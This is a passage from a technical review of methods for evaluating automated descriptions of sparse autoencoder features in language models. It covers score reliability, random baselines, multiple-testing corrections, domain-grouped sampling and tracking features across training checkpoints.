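Averaged over all 239 Pythia features, the simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on the five draws. If the draws were independent for each feature, an average over this many features should vary by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus were similar and in the same order, which suggests a common cause in the sampling, such as a random seed that picked texts of the same rank for every feature. Such a shift would cancel out when comparing two features on the same draw, but it could badly distort a comparison between two papers.

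Rankings aren't affected by such shifts, but they were unstable too. Van der Ben and colleagues took the $k$ highest-scoring features under two conditions and measured the overlap between the two sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They then divided this by the overlap expected by chance, which is about $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ features. If two top-ten lists from 239 features share two features, the overlap is 2/18 = 0.11, about five times the chance level of 0.02.

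The top-ten lists by detection score had about nine features in common when only the wording changed, but fewer than one on average when the draw changed. That smaller overlap is twice the chance level for Pythia and no better than chance for Apertus. Scores came in steps of 0.05, so ties must have been common and the lists were already partly arbitrary. Still, choosing the ten best-described features from one small test is almost the same as choosing at random.

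The study's main claim is that the pipeline affects scores more than the SAE's architecture does. The researchers scored three kinds of SAE with everything else fixed, and estimated how much of the variance came from architecture and how much from each of the four pipeline choices. Architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. In the eighth, detection on Apertus, it accounted for 15%, compared with 46% for the corpus. A difference in scores between two papers that use different pipelines is therefore poor evidence that one SAE is better. A comparison that uses the same texts and explainer for both SAEs, over several draws, could still be informative.

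Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested reliability, not validity. A score is reliable if it comes out about the same each time, and valid if it measures what it should. The description "stop" would reliably get a high detection score for the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", even though it leaves out the context. The study also used a single scorer and one layer per model, so it may understate how much the pipeline matters.

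### Random baselines

A high score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, because SAEs trained on a model with random weights can score about as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights, then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were about the same in the largest model, but differed more in the smallest models.

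A further control suggests why the random models did so well. Heap and colleagues took the trained model and gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so "file" never had the same vector twice. Scores fell almost to chance. A model with random weights still represents "file" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it. The description "the word *file*" is correct for that direction, and a scorer can easily apply it.

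The researchers measured how far each feature depends on particular tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low.

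Commenters on an early version of the paper gave much the same explanation in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One quoted a similar control from Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work. On a one-layer model with random weights, their method found many features for single tokens such as "span" and "file". The other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them.

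Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score isn't evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned. Anyone who wants to claim that they do should compare the scores with those from a random model, ideally for features with similar token entropy. The result doesn't show that descriptions of trained models' features are wrong, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

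Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The table shows their results for one SAE architecture on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a chosen concept. The editing column measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a word, such as a city's country, without changing others.

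| SAE | Average detection score | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | only about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near tie between the first two rows is less surprising than it looks, because the decoder still had plenty of room to learn. "Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its start, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. The encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, was trained without restriction.

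When the encoder was random, far fewer features had good descriptions, and when the decoder was fully random, editing worked much less well. So each test detects randomness in the part of the SAE it depends on. But probing accuracy fell surprisingly little. Among 73,728 features, some will track a concept fairly well even if their encoder vectors are random. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

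Random baselines are useful for other measures too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries trained from different random seeds. When compute was limited, the similarity between them could be within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

### When careful descriptions score badly

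In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B by hand. They wanted descriptions to be accurate, short and clear about their limits, and to mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen descriptions failed:

| Failure | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that misses a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
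| Output feature described by its inputs | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for times in event announcements |

The estimate that about 15% of features are output features comes from only 50 features in one layer, so the true rate for that layer could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%, and the overall failure rate from 26% to 52%.

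They then built an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its descriptions, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and steer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did all the automated describing and scoring. For the 27 features with descriptions from all three, the average scores in percent were:

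| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The post's summary compares the experts' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is for detection alone. The experts' average over all three scores was 68%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores. If a feature has no clean pattern, no short description can predict it well. They grouped the features by how much of their activation falls on their most common token. The best average score by any method was 92% in the most concentrated group and 77% in the most diffuse one. They also argue that the scorer penalizes careful descriptions. The experts looked at weaker activations, which are more varied than the strongest ones,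 and added qualifications to cover them. The scorer may have been worse at applying these descriptions.

A ceiling could explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored so much lower than both. In the most concentrated group, where the ceiling is highest, the experts averaged 70%, the agent 92% and Delphi 90%. People aren't generally bad at this task either, since a human explainer in Paulo and colleagues' test scored as well as Llama 70B.

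One feature gives more direct evidence that the scorer was at fault. The experts described it as active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and their description scored 59% on detection. Delphi's description mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. Any text that contains "so far" fits both descriptions, and few random texts contain any of the three phrases. A competent scorer should therefore have done at least about as well with the experts' description, and a stronger scorer than Haiku might have.

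The experts described the output feature from the table above as anticipating a word related to applications. Their description scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Detection isn't a fair test of this kind of description, because the scorer would have to guess what comes next in each text to use it.

Some of the experts' descriptions may not have been better, though. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by their own criteria, and a generation test or difficult negative examples would have been a useful check. Still, the scorer seems to explain much of why the experts scored lower. Limits set by the features may plausibly explain the differences between groups, but the evidence for those differences is weak because most groups had only five features.

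The scoring also affected how the agent worked. The agent rarely used its steering tool, since steering didn't improve its scores, and its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

### Selecting from many candidates

On one feature, the agent tried 45 rephrasings in a row and gained about two percentage points. If all 45 were equally good and each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 2.2 points above average by luck alone. Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring of many descriptions will therefore tend to overestimate how good it is.

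The same problem is much larger when a researcher searches a whole dictionary for features related to, say, deception. Suppose the researcher tests whether each of 262,144 features is more active on deceptive texts, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate. If none of the features is related to deception, about 2,600 will still pass. If 200 are related and the test detects 160 of them, about 2,780 features will pass, and 94% of those will be false positives. An explainer given only the deceptive texts on which a false positive was active may well describe it as a deception feature.

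*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known demonstration of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model. Some components of its activations still correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% significance level.

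The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of features tested. To keep the chance of even one false find below 5% among 262,144 features, each would have to pass at 0.05/262,144, or about 0.0000002. Many real but moderate associations would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the expected *share* of false finds to some level $q$. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

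$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $m$ is the number of tests. It then keeps the first $i$ features. For example, if five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, and $q$ is 0.1, it keeps the first three, since 0.05 is below 3/5 × 0.1 = 0.06. Bonferroni at the same level would keep only two.

Many researchers get p-values by shuffling the labels that mark texts as deceptive and checking how often a feature scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Twenty shuffles are enough to test one feature at the 5% level, but meeting the Bonferroni threshold above would take over five million. A method that needs far fewer shuffles is to record the highest score that *any* feature reaches in each one. A feature that beats the highest score in all 20 shuffles passes at the 5% level for the whole dictionary.

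Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, instead used knockoffs, artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the real features but carry no extra information about the label. The number of copies that beat their originals is used to estimate how many real features look useful by chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M on film reviews and kept 129 at a target of 10% false finds.

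The 75% of features that failed the test may still be related to sentiment, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. Some may be redundant with other features, and others may be too weakly associated with sentiment to detect with 4,096 reviews. The guarantee also assumes that the copies imitate the features well, which is uncertain here because the method used a bell curve to model activations that are mostly zero.

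A corrected threshold only removes associations that could easily be due to chance. The word "file" does activate a feature in a random transformer, so that association would pass any threshold. Only a random baseline would show that the model didn't have to learn it. A real association also doesn't guarantee that the feature affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They chose this example afterwards, but across four models, features selected by correlation also had smaller effects than features selected with gradients.

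### Held-out texts, shuffled descriptions and repeated draws

Features and descriptions that pass a score threshold have inflated scores, and scoring them again on new texts corrects this. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. Descriptions can likewise be written and selected on one set of texts and scored on another. The drop in score can be large. For detection on Pythia, where the ICC across draws is 0.18, a feature that scores 0.13 above average on one draw should score only about 0.02 above average on the next.

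The new texts have to stay unused until the end, because an agent that sees its score on them after every revision is selecting on them too. Exploratory work doesn't need this precaution if the researcher treats its results as hypotheses and tests them later on other texts.

To check how much of a score depends on the description, a researcher can give each feature the description of another random feature and run the same test. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, these random descriptions scored 0.51, while the real ones usually scored 0.74. Guessing would score 0.5, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing came from the descriptions. If the shuffled score is much higher than guessing, the scorer may be relying on something else, such as a difference in style between the activating and inactive texts. Shuffling can't reveal that a description is too broad, because a broad description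 such as "stop" would still score far better than a random one.

Repeated draws reduce the noise itself. If the errors on different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over $n$ draws follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_n = \frac{n \cdot \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. For Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take about 40 draws. The ICC estimates for simulation and purity were at or below zero, so averaging might not help until researchers find out why the scores shift so much between draws.

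Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking stability on a sample of features before interpreting any scores. They advise caution if the ICC across draws is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they sampled examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Scoring 250 features on five draws of 100 texts each would cost about $7 at Paulo and colleagues' price for detection with Llama.

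## Grouping the samples by domain

A description can fit a feature well on one kind of text and badly on another, and a pooled list of examples may not show the difference. Before anyone trained SAEs on language models at scale, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a single BERT neuron could seem to represent one simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another.

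### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The researchers ran sentences from four datasets through BERT: questions from the website Quora, questions paired with possible answers, Wikipedia articles and books. For each neuron, they collected the sentences from each dataset that activated it most strongly. People looked at each set and noted any pattern the sentences shared. For comparison, they also looked at the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in activation space, and at sets of random sentences.

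They found patterns in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Someone who looked at one dataset would usually have found a clear meaning, and often a different one in a second dataset. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the strongest examples is very weak evidence that a direction is special.

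Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of text in ordinary corpora. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close to one another and to share a topic or form. If the Quora questions farthest along a neuron's direction are about cooking and the Wikipedia sentences farthest along it are about football clubs, the neuron will look like a cooking neuron on one dataset and a football neuron on the other. Some directions track a global concept, which changes along the direction in any text. Others track a concept within one dataset only, or happen to point at a small cluster of similar sentences.

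SAE features are probably less prone to this, because each is inactive on most text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence. But the same mistake can happen when the examples come from a narrow corpus or are nearly all from one kind of text.

### Describing a feature in each domain

The remedy is to measure and describe the feature separately on each kind of text. A researcher first divides the corpus into domains, such as code, law and medicine. For each domain $g$, the pipeline records the number of tokens $T_g$, the number of activations $n_g$ and how strong they are. The feature's share in each domain is then

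$$p_g = \frac{n_g/T_g}{\sum_h n_h/T_h}$$

The entropy of these shares is $H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$, and its maximum for $G$ domains is $\log_2 G$. Heap and colleagues applied the same measure to tokens. The shares use rates because domains rarely have the same size. For example, a feature might be active 400 times per million tokens of code and 40 times per million tokens of law. In a corpus with one million tokens of code and 20 million of law, the raw counts would be 400 and 800, so the feature would look mainly legal.

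In the following invented example, each domain has one million tokens, and an explainer sees examples from only one domain at a time.

| Domain | Activations | Share | Typical strength | Description from this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 90% | 8 | "terminating a running process" |
| Law | 40 | 9% | 5 | "termination of a contract" |
| Medicine | 4 | 1% | 5 | "termination of a pregnancy" |

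The entropy is 0.136 + 0.313 + 0.061 ≈ 0.51 bits, and the maximum for three domains is $\log_2 3$ ≈ 1.58 bits. A feature spread evenly over $2^{0.51}$ ≈ 1.4 domains would have the same entropy, so this feature is strongly concentrated in code.

A pooled list of the 40 strongest examples would probably contain only code, and the explainer would describe the feature as "terminating a running process". Sampling 40 examples at random from all 444 activations would help only a little. On average, 36 would come from code and fewer than four from law, and there would be a 68% chance that none came from medicine. The mistake would also be hard to detect from the score, because a description that picks out every activating text in code and none elsewhere still has 90% recall on the pooled sample.

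The researcher can combine the three separate descriptions into a better one, "the word *terminate* and its forms", and test it on legal and medical texts that contain "end" or "stop" instead. Entropy alone would not have led to this description, because it only measures where a feature is active. A feature with the maximum entropy could still mean something different in each domain.

The extra descriptions take little effort to write, but they are most useful for features that matter to the project and have enough examples in at least two domains.

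### Agreement, disagreement and silence

If the descriptions from several domains agree, the meaning probably isn't an accident of one corpus. Using each domain's description to predict the feature's activity in the other domains is a better test, because two descriptions can agree only because both are vague, and two with different wording can pick out the same texts. In the example, the descriptions from code and law would each fail in the other domain, while the combined description should work in both.

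If a feature's descriptions differ between domains, the feature may have one broader meaning, as here, or two unrelated ones, in which case the description needs two parts. The difference may also be noise, since scores vary considerably even between similar corpora ("How far the scores can be trusted"). One check is to split a single domain into two random halves and describe the feature in each. If these two descriptions differ about as much as those from different domains, the difference between domains is probably noise.

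A feature's inactivity in a domain is harder to interpret than its activity. If a feature is never active in a million tokens, its true rate could plausibly still be as high as three per million. The domain may also lack the concept. If the medical texts never mention terminating anything, for example, the feature's inactivity there is no evidence about the description. But the description is too broad if the texts often mention it and the feature stays inactive.

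Translations can separate these cases because the content is the same in every group. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions were about content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

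| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrase. For example, a feature described as "political leaders" was active on three versions of a sentence about a leader named Hu but not on the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The description doesn't mention this exception. Karne suggests that the features are least reliable on the languages and scripts rarest in the model's training data, though the study doesn't test this directly.

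The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian, which gave those languages an advantage, and so treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and in layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as inactive may have been active earlier.

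The result also reflects the features themselves more than the quality of their descriptions. Including features whose descriptions were not about content made no significant difference. A more careful explainer could state the limits of such a feature, but only if given examples from more than one language.

### Features that belong to one language

Researchers can also use entropy across groups to search a whole set of dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features specific to one of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs have 131,072 features in each of 16 layers, about two million in total. For each language, they used 40,000 to 120,000 tokens and measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active. For each feature, they then normalized the shares across languages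 to add up to 1 and computed the entropy. A feature spread evenly over all 15 languages would have an entropy of ln 15 ≈ 2.71.

A feature can have low entropy just because its few activations happened to fall in one language. The researchers therefore required a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in some language. They counted it as specific to that language if it was active less than half as often in every other language. The "terminate" feature would meet this last condition for code, because its rate in law is only a tenth as high, but it is active on only 0.04% of the tokens in code, far below the required 10%. The method finds features that track the language itself, such as those for common endings and function words, and leaves out rare features for a topic.

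It found 540 features, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. On a separate dataset, counting the active features for each language identified a text's language nearly as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. English was a partial exception, perhaps because the SAEs divide English into narrower features.

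Describing and scoring all 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. The median detection score was 0.75, and features with lower entropy tended to score higher. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall 0.64. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to writing descriptions from the strongest examples, which often came from only a few languages.

In some cases, the strongest examples came from the wrong language. One feature met the conditions for Japanese but was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Another counted as Turkish but also responded to verb endings in Romance languages. This can happen because features are selected by how often they are active but described from the examples where they are most strongly active. Describing the first feature separately on Japanese and Bulgarian text would show whether what it responds to in the two languages has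 anything in common.

### Dictionaries trained on one domain

An SAE trained on general text may lack features for a specialized domain. In that case, choosing better examples won't help, and the researcher needs new features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, about 50 million tokens from 195,000 questions and answers. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the results with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs.

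On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations. A linear map from the activations could also predict less of the SAEs' errors, which suggests that they missed fewer features.

The descriptions were also more specific. Examples from the medical SAE include "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.94. Those from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an", with scores of 0.98 and 0.94. So the Gemma Scope features in these examples were about as easy to describe correctly, but a doctor would learn much less from them.

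The comparison favors the medical SAEs because they were trained on medical text, and it doesn't show how they perform on other text. The training text is also narrow in form, with about 94% of the examples coming from one set of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format so that the SAE would need fewer features for the structure of the text, but as a result the dictionary may not suit clinical notes or research papers.

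Features from such a dictionary could create the same illusion as BERT's neurons if researchers describe them using only medical text. One feature responds to "prolapse" in sentences about heart valves and the uterus, but on ordinary text it might respond just as strongly to "collapse" or "relapse". Running the features on general text as well would show how much each description depends on the domain.

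An earlier experiment with Gemma 2B, using textbooks as the domain, compared three ways to target it:

- fine-tuning a general SAE on the textbooks;
- training a small new SAE on the textbooks alone;
- training a small SAE to predict what the general SAE fails to reconstruct on the textbooks.

The first two methods preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But fine-tuning hardly changed what activated each feature, so the strongest examples stayed the same and there was nothing new to describe. The third method found features that were rarer in web text and less similar to existing ones. Two people rated 100 features from each of the two small SAEs without knowing which was which, and they also judged the third method's features more specific to the subject. The third method therefore seems the best choice for finding and describing concepts that the general dictionary lacks.

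Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested this third method on a larger scale in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. The second SAE learns to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from an activation $x$, where $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of $x$. Adding the second SAE's output $\hat{e}$ gives $x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$. With only 1,024 extra features on Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance explained rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry and from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian. The table compares several methods on transcripts of United Nations debates.

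| Method | Variance explained, UN debates | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.69 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| New features added to the general SAE | 0.774 | 0.716 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 0.515 |

Full fine-tuning fits the debates best but ruins the dictionary for general text. The second SAE avoids this, though adding new features and training only those works almost as well. Keeping the general SAE unchanged also keeps its existing descriptions valid, so only the 1,024 new features need describing.

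The new features can be harder to interpret, however. The second SAE learns whatever the first one missed, which may include part of a concept that the first SAE already represents imperfectly. An explainer might describe such a feature as a new concept when it is really a correction to an old one. Comparing its direction with those in the general dictionary would help to catch this. ("Telling a bad description from a bad direction" covers how far SAEs trained on different data share features.)

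### Choosing the groups

Dividing a corpus by domain soon leaves too few examples of a feature in each group. Many features in a large dictionary are active 200 times or fewer in 10 million tokens, an average of at most 20 activations per domain if the corpus is split into ten equal domains. To collect 40 medical examples of the "terminate" feature, a researcher would need about 10 million tokens of medical text. It is better to leave a domain without a description than to write one from four examples, which may all come from the same document.

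Small counts are also sensitive to errors in the grouping. If 1% of the tokens in the medical group were really code, those tokens would produce about four activations, as many as the whole group had. Reading the four examples would show whether they are code.

A larger danger is that domains often differ in format as well as topic. Suppose a feature responds to the layout of exam questions. It is active 300 times per million tokens in exam questions and twice per million in articles, whether the subject is medicine or law. If exam questions make up 90% of the medical corpus and 10% of the legal corpus, and articles make up the rest, the feature will be active about 270 times per million tokens in medicine and 32 in law. It will look like a medical feature even though the topic doesn't affect it.

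Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found evidence of this problem in searches for features that represent reasoning. Researchers often look for these by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. But the solutions also contain many more phrases like "Let's break down" and "We are given", so a feature that responds to the phrases will pass the same test. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest standardized difference

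$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of a feature's highest activation on each text and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. Counting only large effects, the range was 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

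They tested 248 of the remaining features with Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the model wrote texts that activated it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased solutions so that they no longer activated it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This result is not decisive, because the model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Since no feature passed, it is unclear whether a feature for any abstract concept could. The insertion test is stronger evidence that the comparison had selected many features because of the wording of the texts.

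Choosing comparison texts in the same format removes much of the problem. To find features for biology, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared a biology textbook with textbooks on world history and geology, so that features for textbook prose would be active in all three. They shortlisted a feature if it was active often enough in the biology book, more characteristic of that book than of the others, or concentrated in particular chapters. They then checked whether the described concept was visible in the biology examples, belonged to biology, and was distinctive compared with the other books.

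This could remove some real biology features, such as one for fossils that is also active in the geology book. With only one book per subject, a feature could also reflect the book's style or examples rather than its subject, so several books on each subject would be a better test.

For web text, existing labels make it easier to separate topic from format. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format independently, so a recipe counts as a tutorial in format whatever its topic. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) provides 24 trillion tokens of documents, each labeled by topic, format, complexity and quality. A researcher can use these labels to compare medical articles with legal ones, and medical questions with legal ones. In the exam example, the apparent preference for medicine would disappear in both comparisons.

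Labels that exist beforehand also make it harder to choose a grouping just because it gives an interesting result. Trying many groupings until one looks significant produces false positives, just as testing many features does. A grouping that someone thought of after reading the examples can still be right, but it needs testing on other documents. Different passages from the documents already read are not enough, because two passages from the same contract, for example, are likely to activate the same features.

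## Comparing training checkpoints at intervals

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed one feature in an early layer of Pythia-410M through training. In the untrained model, the feature was active on the word "firm" both when it meant a company and when it didn't, as in "hold firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, most of the examples that activated it most strongly were about companies, but one was about a firm mattress. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, all of them were about companies, including "prestigious law firm".

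A history like this can improve a description. The inputs a feature first responded to suggest near misses to test on the final model, such as "a firm mattress", where this feature might still be weakly active. SAEs find describable features even in randomly initialized models ("How far the scores can be trusted"), so a feature that was present at step 0 is weaker evidence of something the model learned. A feature that split off from a broader one may have gaps where other features from the same split are active instead. A feature that began to affect a task just as the model learned that task is a better candidate for explaining the ability than one that was present long before. These are only clues, and the description still has to fit the final model.

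Researchers can compare checkpoints only if somebody saved them during training. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, and Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2 have 609 each. The developers of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 released none from partway through pretraining, so most of this research uses small, older models.

The main difficulty is recognizing the same feature in two checkpoints. Two separately trained SAEs number their features differently and may divide the same activations differently. Matching features by direction is also unreliable, because the directions rotate as the model trains. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most features' directions before about step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterward.

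### Matching separate SAEs by activity

One solution is to train an SAE on each checkpoint and pair up the features that are active on the same tokens. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, ran the SAEs from consecutive checkpoints on the same sample of text. They computed the Pearson correlation $r$ between the activations of each feature at one checkpoint and each feature at the next, with the same formula as in simulation scoring. An algorithm then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a pair if $r$ was at least 0.5, and counted the unpaired features as having appeared or disappeared.

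Pairing features one-to-one across checkpoints hides cases where a feature has split. Suppose an early checkpoint has the "terminate" feature from "Grouping the samples by domain", with 444 activations across code, law and medicine. A later checkpoint has one feature for the 400 activations in code and another for the 40 in law. If we count each activation as on or off, their correlations with the early feature are about 400/√(444 × 400) = 0.95 and 40/√(444 × 40) = 0.30. The pairing therefore treats the code feature as the continuation of the early feature and the law feature as new, although both came from the early feature.

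Matching can also make a feature seem to disappear when it hasn't, because two SAEs may learn different features even from identical activations. If a feature that persists has a 90% chance of being matched at each step, it has only a 53% chance of being matched six steps in a row. Matching can also make a feature seem to persist when it hasn't. A correlation of 0.5 allows a lot of change, so a chain of acceptable matches can end at a feature that has little in common with the first.

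A useful control is to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint from different random starts and match their features. If only 70% of features match in this control, then a 63% match rate between two checkpoints suggests that about 90% of features persisted.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, combined two measures on an image model. They applied the SAE from one checkpoint unchanged to the others, and they also searched each checkpoint's own SAE for the feature with the most similar activity. A feature that is still present can score low on the first measure because it has rotated or split, and on the second because the other SAE failed to learn it, so they took the higher of the two scores. This reduces false disappearances, but the best match among up to 960 features will sometimes be high by chance, so the method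 needs a baseline as well.

### Starting each SAE from the last

Xu and colleagues avoided matching features between checkpoints with a method called SAE-Track. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, used its weights as the starting point for the SAE on the second, and so on. Since the model changes little between neighboring checkpoints, feature 500 in one SAE usually develops into feature 500 in the next.

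This also saves a lot of compute. In the main example, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed 5 to 15 million. For nearly 60 checkpoints, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had been trained from scratch. The last SAE in the series behaved much like one trained on the final checkpoint in the usual way.

A feature can keep the same number while its meaning changes completely. Xu and colleagues inspected the strongest examples of 256 features across checkpoints and found that some kept their meaning, some moved to a different one, and some began as noise and became coherent. When a feature moves to an unrelated meaning, it isn't clear that the model itself changed, because the SAE may just have reused a slot in its dictionary. Xu and colleagues present SAE-Track as a tool for studying general patterns, and say that strictly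 following each early feature isn't feasible.

Early features could also fill the dictionary and leave too little room for later ones. To check this, Xu and colleagues started from the final SAE and worked backwards. The overall course of feature formation looked the same, so the general pattern probably doesn't come from the order of training, though this doesn't confirm the histories of individual features.

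Tracking features across checkpoints can also fail. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, almost all activations briefly pointed in the same direction, and features changed abruptly around that time. Xu and colleagues recommend starting to track features after such a period.

### One crosscoder for all checkpoints

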